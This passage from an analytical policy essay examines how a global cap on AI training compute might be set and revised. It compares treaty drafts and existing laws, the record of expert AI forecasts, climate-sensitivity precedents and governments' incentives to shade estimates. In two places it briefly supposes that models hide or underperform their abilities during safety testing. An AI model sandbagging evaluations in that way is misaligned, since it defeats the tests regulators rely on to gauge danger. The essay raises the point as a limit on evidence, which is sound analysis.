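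The margin is small. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, developers could match DeepSeek-V3 within the cap after one year. A single discovery could use up the margin faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Their draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. Without this restriction, the cap would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary consumer computers.

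An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), proposed a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP and regulation from 10^21. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a companion paper written for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, explains why. It cites a 1998 forecast that computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s, GPT-4's high scores on professional exams, and predictions that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. It adds that most AI development uses far less than 10^24 FLOP. The first three points are reasons to act quickly, and the last is a reason to think the cap would not be too burdensome, but none of them favours 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25.

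The two drafts are also two years apart. With training efficiency tripling each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2025 achieved what would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, so if Miotti's cap was right, the later one was nine times too high. The drafts also count FLOP differently. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit operations or count every operation in whatever format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total. Both drafts nevertheless set the cap at 10^24, which suggests that the figure appeals partly because it is round.

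Other proposals vary more. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for international rules ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold spread. Much of this spread reflects differences in what the rules would do. Two of the proposals they reviewed would let only a joint international laboratory train models above a threshold, and their thresholds, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, differ only tenfold.

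### Who may change the number

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, a "conditional AI safety treaty", gives no figure. A compute threshold would decide which models AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models) have to examine, and development of a model would pause if they found its risk unacceptable. The three proposals differ most in how they would handle revision:

| Proposal | Level | Who may change it | Procedure | Evidence |
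|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring from 10^22 | A technical body, subject to veto by the United States or China | The body's director can make urgent changes at once; they lapse after 30 days unless both countries approve | Tests of models trained under the agreement, and signs of progress in algorithms or prompting |
| Miotti | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation from 10^21 | The member states, and later an international agency | A conference in Geneva at least once a year | Improvements in algorithms and techniques; "compelling evidence" of safety to lift the ban |
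| Scholefield and colleagues | Left open | AI safety institutes | The institutes set and revise the threshold, and states pause any model found too risky | Tests during development, and developers' own safety arguments |

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus between the United States and China protects the limits against pressure to relax them. But the same rule can keep a cap in place after it has become too loose. If the technical body finds that models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP are dangerous, its director can lower the cap that day, but the change lapses after a month if either country withholds approval. The draft schedules a general review conference only every three years, though according to its own commentary this may be too slow.

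Miotti's draft has more frequent reviews, which are expected to lower the threshold, but its articles on review include no voting rule. If the member states had to agree unanimously, the one that gained most from a loose cap could block any attempt to tighten it. The later agency would solve this problem only if the states let it act against a member's wishes.

An error in the threshold would do less damage under the conditional treaty. If the threshold is too low, the institutes examine some harmless models; if it is too high, they miss some dangerous ones, which is worse, but they can lower it without a conference's approval. The main difficulty would be in the tests instead. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but would require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. The treaty would also need a rule for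 inconclusive tests, which companies faced in 2025 when assessing biological weapons risks. Miotti would require the developer to provide positive evidence of safety before going ahead, as with a nuclear plant.

### The thresholds already in law

Governments have already set compute thresholds without an agreed estimate of where dangerous capabilities begin. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that used the same figure, but its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and also uses 10^26. Developers of models above that threshold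 must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks.

These figures were based on the size of existing models and were meant to single out the few largest developers. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models, which fairly described the frontier when legislators chose the number. The American figure was higher than the training compute of any model publicly known in 2023, so it would have applied to nobody at first.

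Officials can revise the thresholds more easily than most laws. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Commission can update the EU threshold without a full vote in Parliament. The executive order gave the same task to the US Secretary of Commerce, and SB 1047 would have given it to a state agency.

The treaty drafts set their cap at 10^24 FLOP, and a run of that size has a 0.4% chance of reaching onset on the example distribution. The EU's duties for systemic risk begin at 10^25 FLOP, where the chance is 2.3%, and California's reporting rules begin at 10^26, where it is 9%. The drafts would therefore ban runs that are too small to trigger either set of rules. Such duties would normally begin at a lower level than a ban, but legislators aimed them at the few largest developers, whereas the treaty drafters wanted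 a level they believed to be safe. The laws set a precedent for governments choosing a FLOP figure by judgement, but only where a mistake would mean some unnecessary reports and tests for companies.

### Defending a number that nobody measured

A cap would require far greater sacrifices, and nobody could give opponents a scientific reason for setting it at 10^24 FLOP rather than 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. A president would have to defend all of that at home, even though the cap's own proponents call the number a guess.

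If countries don't use evidence to set the cap, national pride may determine the number. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let Britain and the United States each keep five tons of battleships for every three that Japan kept. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio as a mark of inferior status, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. A single cap for every country avoids ratios, but countries could bargain over exemptions instead. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and each country would have its own list of projects it wanted exempted.

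Supporters can reply that governments often set limits this way. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour works because everyone knows what it is and the police can measure it, even though driving at 51 is only slightly more dangerous. Many arms limits work the same way. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and in the START treaty of 1991 they each agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 warheads on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. No scientific finding showed that danger began above 6,000 warheads. Scher and colleagues add that a number prevents the disputes that vague words would cause. They also point out that the naval treaty and START set limits below what countries already had, so the parties had to scrap dozens of warships and thousands of warheads. A cap below today's largest models would therefore have precedent.

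Speed limits and arms treaties are better precedents for the politics of a compute cap than for its safety. Traffic authorities have crash records and can see what happens when they change a limit. Arms negotiators knew what the weapons did and mainly wanted a stable balance, which a limit of 5,000 warheads might have provided about as well as one of 7,000. A compute cap is meant to keep developers below the point where dangerous capabilities begin, but nobody knows where that point is. A cap set above it would impose most of the burdens and miss its main purpose. An approximate number is therefore easier to justify for dangers that grow gradually with compute, as cyberattacks may, than for any that appear suddenly. Scher and colleagues themselves say the precedents show that such limits are feasible, not that they would work for AI.

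A cap on training could still turn out to be one of the ineffective measures that Bengio and colleagues warn about in the evidence dilemma, if developers get most of their future gains from computation at the time of use. Scher and colleagues see early signs of this shift and expect their agreement to work only if governments adopt it soon. That strengthens their case for acting quickly, but it also means that a government could suffer politically for imposing a cap and find a few years later that training was the wrong thing to limit.

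### What a cap still needs from scientists

Once a cap exists, somebody has to revise it, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a method that does not require an estimate of onset. Scientists would give models a broad set of capability tests and record how much training compute it takes to reach a given score. When a new model reaches that score with less, an expert panel would lower the cap. The simplest rule would be

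new cap = old cap × (compute needed now / compute needed before)

If reaching a given test score took 3 × 10^24 FLOP last year and takes 10^24 this year, the rule lowers a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^23. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and they leave open which tests to use. The rule holds the risk roughly steady if the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls at the same rate as the compute needed for the tested ones. But it does not correct an error in the initial cap, so a cap that starts ten times too high stays that way.

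To correct that, scientists would have to look for danger below the cap. The technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft could test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and check whether new prompting methods reveal new abilities in older models. Finding a dangerous ability would be a reason to lower the cap at once. Negative results would be weaker evidence, since a model may perform below its ability when tested, and they are a poor guide to the larger models that the cap bans.

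Governments could impose the cap without a scientific consensus but might need one to raise or lift it. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for ending their proposed halt, including a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) with years of success behind it and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. Miotti's treaty would require "compelling evidence" that an international agency can build human-level AI safely, but Miotti admits that experts do not yet know how to demonstrate this kind of safety. A government that doubts the danger therefore has good reason to object, because it would be agreeing to a temporary measure that no one yet knows how to end.

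One remedy is to agree in advance on what evidence would change the cap. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's advice to "think backwards" from a result that would persuade policymakers and the public, and then design practical tests that come close to it. Such a result might come from a controlled trial in which people without training tried to make a biological weapon with a model's help. Righetti was discussing evidence for a pause, but negotiators could use the same method to decide what evidence would justify lifting restrictions, and write into the treaty which results would lower the cap and which would raise it.

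## How accurate expert ranges have been in AI and climate science

A likelihood range for onset compute is useful only if the experts who produce it can judge how wrong they might be. No panel has published such a range, so we can't check one directly, but we can check experts' estimates of other quantities. The dates of some expert forecasts of AI progress have passed, and those forecasts mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Climate scientists have been estimating one uncertain quantity since 1979, and their range was, if anything, too wide.

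### Forecasts of AI progress

Bengio and colleagues quote experts who gave a 50% chance that AI models would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take leading mathematicians days to solve. The best models scored under 2% when it came out in 2024.

The forecasts come from a monthly survey that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. For a quantity such as a test score, each expert gives three values, with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that the true figure will be lower. The organisers decide in advance how each question will be settled and pay prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Staff of the leading AI companies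 were less willing to take part, making up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. Reweighting the answers to correct for this and other differences barely changed the results. An AI panel would struggle to run a much more careful survey.

The best FrontierMath score was 19% when the experts made their forecasts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a best score of 88% by mid-2026, so models had passed the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 about four and a half years early.

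One result above a median is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because half of all results should land there. The size of this miss is stronger evidence. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030, but models reached 94% by September 2026. Roughly three-quarters of the experts therefore thought models probably would not reach 90% within five years, and models passed that level in little more than one.

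A few months earlier, forecasters had seemed fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares one-year forecasts for 2025 with what happened. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected a top score of 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They did worse on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where their forecast was 20 points too low. A government that checked the mathematics record in January 2026 would have had good reason to trust it, shortly before the forecasts went badly wrong.

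According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025. This was a warning sign, because experts had expected the best model to reach only 55% by 2027. A panel estimating onset compute should therefore ask evaluators about rare successes as well as average scores, since a model that completes a dangerous task once in fifty attempts may be close to doing it reliably.

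FrontierMath is only one benchmark, but a wider comparison found a similar pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. These results call for some caution because Todd chose which forecasts to score and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But Todd's own forecasts were also too low, including one of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026.

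The superforecasters' result is awkward for anyone who hopes to choose a panel by past accuracy. They earned their reputation on questions about elections and wars, and it did not carry over. (Company leaders have the better recent record on AI, but they also have the most money riding on where governments set a cap.)

Experts have since revised their views slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a new round of the same survey, held in April and May. On a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, where level 8 is comparable to electricity, experts who answered both rounds moved up by 0.20 on average and superforecasters by 0.39. The survey also asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen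 this century. Assuming it does, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

Those dates will take decades to check, but one short-term forecast from the same round was nearly met before the survey closed. Experts forecast the length of the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, evaluators published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

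A smaller study, METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), asked 8 people with experience of forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters about a sharp acceleration. METR, which evaluates AI models, based the question on *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. A model trained with twice the compute, using algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, has four times the effective compute. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecaster said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%.

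METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems were outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%. Nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters, so much of the original gap seems to have been about whether AI would reach that level. The groups still disagreed about the effects on society. Superforecasters put the probability of each of four extreme events, such as a halving of world energy use in a year, below 0.5%, while the AI forecasters' medians were all above 18%. The gap remained when they were asked to suppose a threefold acceleration.

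METR rightly calls these results suggestive, since there were only 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The results are still useful to a panel because they show that a well-chosen test result can settle one disagreement without settling another. Experts on onset compute might agree about which models can help a novice in the laboratory but still disagree about whether that help is dangerous.

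### Whether early arrivals mean lower onset compute

These forecasts are all about dates, or scores at a given date, but a cap depends on compute. If an ability arrives earlier than forecast, experts may have overestimated the compute it needs (its onset compute), or they may only have underestimated how fast developers would scale up.

Let C be the training compute of the largest model today and D the onset compute with today's methods. Suppose developers multiply their largest runs by a each year and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. The capability then becomes reachable after

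t = log(D / C) / (log a + log g) years

Take C as 10^26 FLOP and D as the example distribution's median of 10^28. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. With efficiency tripling each year, as before, the formula gives 1.7 years, or about 20 months. Now suppose that the capability turns up after only 12 months. Any one of three mistakes could explain it:

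| What the panel got wrong | True value | Training compute of the first dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Onset compute at the start | 10^27.2 FLOP, not 10^28 | 10^26.7 FLOP |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 20-fold a year, not threefold | 10^26.7 FLOP |
| Growth in training runs | 33-fold a year, not fivefold | 10^27.5 FLOP |

The panel had expected onset compute to fall to 10^27.5 FLOP by then. If the third mistake was to blame, its estimate was right and a cap based on it would have worked. If either of the others was to blame, the estimate was about seven times too high by that date. Analysts can distinguish these two cases by the training compute of the model that surprised everyone, but not by the date alone.

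Faster hardware growth probably explains little of the timing errors in the recent AI forecasts. Both groups in METR's study thought a sharp acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and expected the fastest gains to come from techniques applied after initial training. Those techniques, such as using extra computation when the model is run, lower the training compute at which an ability appears. The timing errors are therefore some evidence that a panel surveying the same experts would overestimate the training compute at which dangerous capabilities begin, which is the more dangerous way to be wrong.

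The size of the overestimate is unknown. If an expert expected effective compute to grow 15-fold a year (fivefold from larger runs and threefold from better algorithms), a miss of four and a half years corresponds to a factor of almost 200,000. Many experts surely expected growth to slow, but even at threefold a year the factor is 140, which is larger than the factor of 32 that makes up one standard deviation of the example distribution.

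Applying either factor to biological weapons would be rash. Developers can check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, so they can train models on enormous numbers of problems. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether the gains will carry over to other fields. Hacking resembles mathematics because an attack on a test network either works or fails, and the forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress on Cybench. Laboratory work gives slower and messier feedback, so a panel would have more reason to lower its estimate for cyberattack than for biology.

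If the correction lowered the median tenfold, to 10^27 FLOP, every government's cap would also fall tenfold, and the chance that a run of 10^26 FLOP reaches onset would rise from 9% to 25%. A correction that large needs better support than a few missed forecasts, so the panel should publish the experts' uncorrected curve and the adjustment separately.

It would also help to forecast the parts of an estimate separately, so that people can later see which part was wrong. One model of AI timelines, the Direct Approach, uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need, then estimates when developers will have it. With Epoch AI's default inputs, it gives a median date of 2036. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares such inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants.

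### The climate number that hardly moved

*Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming of the Earth's surface if carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays there. It resembles onset compute in that policy depends heavily on it and nobody can measure it directly in advance. In 1979, a group of American scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The IPCC's six assessment reports have revisited the figure:

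| Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC first report, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC second report, 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC third report, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | None given |
| IPCC fourth report, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC fifth report, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | None given |
| IPCC sixth report, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

Charney's group based the original range mainly on two climate models, one giving about 2°C and the other about 4°C. The climate modeller Syukuro Manabe later recalled that Charney simply allowed another half a degree on either side.

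By 1990, models were giving results from 1.9°C to 5.2°C, but the IPCC decided this did not justify changing the accepted range. In *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), a study of such decisions, van der Sluijs and colleagues argued that the range had become an anchor that held scientists, modellers and policymakers together. Experts needed a compelling reason to change the numbers but not to keep them, and the numbers stayed the same even as their meaning shifted between the spread of model results and a judgement about the real climate.

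An AI panel could fall into the same habit, because once a treaty contained a cap based on "10^26.6 to 10^29.4 FLOP", members would be reluctant to change the range over a few new results. Keeping the same range did limited harm in climate science because the true value was not changing. But onset compute falls as algorithms improve, so a range left unchanged for ten years would become badly wrong even if it had been accurate at the start.

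The estimated range for climate sensitivity narrowed when researchers combined different kinds of evidence, not when climate models became more powerful. The models available for the IPCC's sixth report gave values from 1.8°C to 5.6°C, a wider range than before. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood et al., 2020) combined the physics of processes such as cloud formation, the warming observed since the nineteenth century, and evidence of ancient climates both colder and warmer than today's. Each was compatible with a wide range of values, but few values fitted all three. The resulting 66% range was 2.6–3.9°C, and the IPCC adopted a similar one the following year.

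The IPCC lowered the bottom of its range again in 2013, partly because studies of recent warming suggested low values. Researchers later concluded that a temporary pattern of ocean warming had made those values misleading. Relying on several kinds of evidence protects against mistakes like this one.

Combining independent sources, such as experiments on models of different sizes, trials with human novices, and records of real incidents, could narrow the estimate of onset compute. If three such sources each gave a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude around the same median, the combined curve would have a standard deviation of 1.5/√3, or about 0.87. The upper end of the "likely" range would be 45 times the lower end instead of 730 times, and the caps of governments with tolerances of 17% and 1% would differ by a factor of 15 instead of 115. The curve would narrow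 this much only if the sources were independent. If models hide their abilities in both the experiments and the trials, those two sources share an error, and their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

Nobody has observed the true climate sensitivity, so this record shows consistency more than accuracy. If the 2021 range is right, every earlier range was wide enough to include the best estimate, and Charney's was remarkably good for its time. But climate sensitivity was much easier to estimate than onset compute is. The top of Charney's range was three times the bottom, and experts on onset compute would consider a range that narrow a very good result.

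### Caution in consensus reports

Climate sensitivity is a favourable case, because the IPCC reported a wide range even when it could say little about the middle. On other questions, it has left out what its authors could not agree on. The fourth report omitted changes in polar ice flow because there was no accepted model of them, so planners who used its projection of 18–59 cm of sea-level rise by the end of the century were allowing nothing for faster ice flow. The fifth report included some of the changes in ice flow, and its upper figure was 82 cm. The chapter *Uncertainty* points out that levees built for the middle of the projections are very different from levees built for the high end.

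The equivalent for an estimate of the compute at which dangerous AI capabilities begin would be a panel that left AI companies' secret methods out of its estimate and said so in a note that negotiators never copied into the treaty.

Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, looked for caution in the wording of the physical science volume of the IPCC's fifth report. They counted 3,191 uses of the IPCC's calibrated terms. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence levels were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The most and least certain terms together never exceeded 8% in any part they analysed. They call this tone remarkably conservative, given how strongly scientists agree that humans are warming the planet.

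The counts are weaker evidence than they look. They leave out statements that the IPCC considers certain enough to print without a qualifier, such as that the climate system is warming. They also depend on which ranges authors choose to publish. If they publish 66% ranges, the word "likely" will appear throughout the report however good their knowledge is, as Herrando-Pérez and colleagues partly acknowledge. And a cautious tone is an error only if the findings deserved more certainty than the IPCC gave them.

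Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), compared projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several important effects of warming. They attributed this to scientific norms: researchers value restraint and scepticism, and lose more standing for raising a false alarm than for missing a real danger. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues add that attacks from people who reject climate science may have made IPCC authors even more cautious. The upward revisions to the burning embers are consistent with this explanation, although new evidence accounts for much of that change.

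Some errors have overstated the danger. The fourth report called it very likely that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, about three centuries earlier than intended. The mistake was not caught in checking, and later authors probably became even more wary of overstatement after the scandal that followed.

For AI, scientific restraint would tend to push estimates of onset compute upwards. A panel member who says that dangerous abilities could begin at 10^25 FLOP risks embarrassment within months, when models of that size show no such abilities, while one who says 10^29 avoids that risk for years. The forecasts of AI progress suggest an error in the same direction, so the two biases would add together.

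### How agreement removes the tail

The survey of AI experts makes it possible to put a rough size on the loss. Across the questions that let them express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to the experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. Suppose the same split held for the example distribution, and that panel members negotiated until they all accepted one typical member's curve. They would keep the uncertainty and lose the disagreement. The variance would fall by about half, and the standard deviation from 1.5 to

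1.5 × √0.49 = 1.05 orders of magnitude

The compromise would leave the median at 10^28 FLOP, and no member would have changed what they thought most likely. But the 1% point would move from 10^24.5 to 10^25.6 FLOP, which is 11 times higher. A government that tolerated a 1% risk and set its cap at the new point would be accepting a risk of about 5% according to the full curve. A government that tolerated a 17% risk would raise its cap only from 10^26.6 to 10^27.0 FLOP. The most cautious governments would therefore lose most, although the compromise would look harmless to anyone who saw only the median.

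Statisticians point out that averaging the curves of forecasters who are each well calibrated can give a pooled curve that is too wide, so some trimming may be justified. The argument would be stronger if AI experts had shown that they were well calibrated.

A panel's range also does not show how much it depends on who is on the panel. Another forty experts might have produced a different one. The chapter *Uncertainty* calls this judgement uncertainty and notes that the IPCC generally does not assess it. An AI panel could get some idea of its size by randomly dividing its members into two groups, having each produce a curve without talking to the other, and publishing both curves.

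The IPCC has shown how to include the tails of a distribution in a consensus finding. In its fifth report, it judged a climate sensitivity of 1.5–4.5°C likely (high confidence), one below 1°C extremely unlikely (high confidence) and one above 6°C very unlikely (medium confidence). Each tail had its own probability and its own rating of the evidence, as in the sample statements about onset compute. If an AI panel did the same, members who could not agree on the wording would at least have to disagree about the tail in public.

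### What a record for onset compute would need

Experts' accuracy in forecasting dates and test scores is only weak evidence of whether they can estimate onset compute. To test that, a panel would need to predict which abilities will appear as training runs grow, and publish the predictions before anyone trains the models. A natural range for each round of predictions is the next tenfold increase in compute, which takes developers about 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year.

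The example distribution already implies such predictions. If evaluators have established that onset is above 10^26 FLOP, the chance that it is at or below 10^27 is

(F(10^27) − F(10^26)) / (1 − F(10^26)) = (0.25 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) ≈ 18%

If the capability does not appear during that rise, the chance that it appears during the next one is 33%, and during the one after that, 50%. These figures assume fixed methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year during the 17 months it takes to reach 10^27, the first figure roughly doubles, to 36%. The panel would have to publish both numbers, because otherwise its members could explain away any surprise as the result of better algorithms.

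A *proper scoring rule* would then reward members for saying what they believe. The best-known one charges a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 25% and reports q expects a penalty of

0.25 × (1 − q)² + 0.75 × q²

which is smallest when q is 0.25. Exaggerating or playing down the danger makes the expected score worse, although a member with a strong political motive may be willing to pay that price.

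The outcomes have to be just as clear. Developers would need to tell the panel how much compute they used, and independent evaluators would need enough access to draw out a model's full ability. The panel would also have to list every prediction at the start, so that nobody could pick out only the accurate ones afterwards.

A non-profit called Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with molecular biology tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. A panel on AI could likewise collect predictions before every such trial and record the training compute of each model involved.

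Experts could get much of their forecasting practice on smaller models, which would be faster than waiting for ever larger ones. They could predict how much training compute it would take for each of fifty harmless skills to appear, and researchers could then train a series of models with between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP using current methods. This would test whether experts can link abilities to compute when methods stay the same, which a panel needs to know. If they failed, that would be a good reason to ignore their ranges, though success would not prove that they could do it for dangerous skills in larger models.

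Even a good record would provide little evidence about the far tail. The expert survey collects no estimates beyond the 25% and 75% points, so it leaves the 1% point untested, and testing that point takes many predictions. Suppose the panel's 1% points were really 5% points, so that capabilities were five times as likely as stated to appear below them. The chance that none did, leaving the error unnoticed, would be 36% with twenty independent predictions and 0.6% with a hundred. If ten capabilities appeared for every tenfold rise in compute, testing a hundred predictions would take about 14 years, and longer if the capabilities tended to arrive together.

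## Why and how governments might shade the estimate

Experts may misjudge AI progress even when they are trying to get it right. A government negotiating a cap may know more than the panel about what its companies' models can do, but still have reasons to report something else. *Shading* means reporting or promoting an estimate that differs from one's real belief in order to influence the outcome of a negotiation. Other governments will find shading hard to recognise, because honest disagreement or a different tolerance for risk can lead to the same proposal.

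### Three routes to the same cap

Suppose one government proposes a cap of 10^24.5 FLOP and another proposes 10^26.6. On the example distribution, whose median is 10^28, those caps correspond to risk tolerances of 1% and 17%, so the second government may accept more risk. Or it may be as cautious as the first but believe that the median is 10^30.1, in which case a 1% tolerance also gives a cap of 10^26.6. Or it may believe the median is 10^28 and accept a 17% risk, but claim the median is 10^30.1 because saying that the danger starts later is easier to defend in public than admitting to that risk.

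An unusual estimate is poor evidence that a government has shaded it, because there is plenty of room for honest disagreement. Jackson and colleagues note that in research on catastrophic AI risk, people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main inputs. UN members also differ immensely in how exposed they are to AI risk and how much of it they will accept, according to the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*.

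A pattern is better evidence. Honest estimates should move when new test results come in, whereas shaded ones should move when the bargaining changes. A government's conduct at home also helps. If it tells the panel that onset is probably near 10^30 FLOP but restricts its own companies' models at 10^27, it may not believe what it told the panel. (It may also be guarding against a different danger, so someone would have to ask.)

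### Which way a government would shade

Governments relaxed about risk would sometimes overstate onset, and cautious ones would sometimes understate it. If a treaty set everyone's cap at the 17% point, a government that privately tolerated only 1% could still get the cap of 10^24.5 it wanted by persuading the panel that the median was 10^25.9.

But governments also care where a cap leaves them relative to rivals. Suppose the leading state has a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and the trailing state's largest model was trained with 10^26. Suppose also that the treaty limits new training runs to the 17% point and lets everyone keep existing models.

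| Median the panel adopts | Cap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27.4 FLOP | 10^26.0 FLOP | The trailing state is stuck at its present level, a tenth of the leader's |
| 10^28 FLOP | 10^26.6 FLOP | The trailing state can get within a factor of 2.7 of the leader, which can build nothing larger |
| 10^29 FLOP | 10^27.6 FLOP | Both can train models almost four times the size of the leader's |

The leading state could overstate the threshold for dangerous capabilities to keep building, or understate it to freeze its rival. It might prefer either result to an estimate in between. The trailing state could overstate the threshold to get room to catch up, or understate it to stop the leader from pulling further away. Understating it would make sense if the trailing state doubted that it could afford larger training runs.

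None of these motives depends on risk tolerance, so knowing that a government was relaxed about risk would not be enough for a panel to tell whether to adjust that government's figure up or down. The panel would also need to know how fast each state expected to grow and whether the treaty covered existing models. The freeze would be temporary in any case. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and both states have the new methods, the trailing state could use 10^26 FLOP to match the leader's old model after about two years.

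### How much an interested government can credibly say

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such messages can convey when the adviser and the decision-maker want different things.

For a cap, the adviser could be a leading state that knows the correct median from secret tests, and the decision-maker a treaty body that knows only that the median lies between 10^24 and 10^32 FLOP, with every value equally likely on the logarithmic scale. Both accept a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Each side's loss is the square of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the cap the body chooses and the cap that side prefers. The state always prefers a higher cap than the body does, by a fixed gap known to both. This gap, as a share of the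 eight-order range, is b.

Exact reports cannot remain informative in this setting. Suppose a state wants an estimate 0.4 orders of magnitude higher than the body does, roughly the gap between tolerances of 17% and 11%. If the body believed whatever it heard, a state that knew the median was 10^28 would report 10^28.4. The body would anticipate this and subtract 0.4. The state would then report 10^28.8, and so on, until the reports conveyed no information.

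Vague statements can still be credible. If the body recognises only "low", "middle" and "high", the state cannot shift the cap by 0.4. It can only move it by a whole category, which may take the cap further from what it wants than the truth would. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under their assumptions, in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own) the adviser reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired part of the proof and confirmed the theorem.

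The number of categories follows from a short calculation. A state whose true median sits exactly on the boundary between two categories must be indifferent between them. With a uniform prior and squared losses, this makes each category longer than the one below it by 4b. Even if the first has almost no length, N categories then take up 2N(N−1)b of the range, so N messages are possible only if

2N(N−1)b < 1

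A gap of 0.4 orders makes b equal to 0.05. Three messages give 0.6, which is allowed, and four give 1.2, which is not. The three categories are:

| Message | True median | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^24 to 10^25.1 FLOP | 1.1 |
| Middle | 10^25.1 to 10^27.7 FLOP | 2.7 |
| High | 10^27.7 to 10^32 FLOP | 4.3 |

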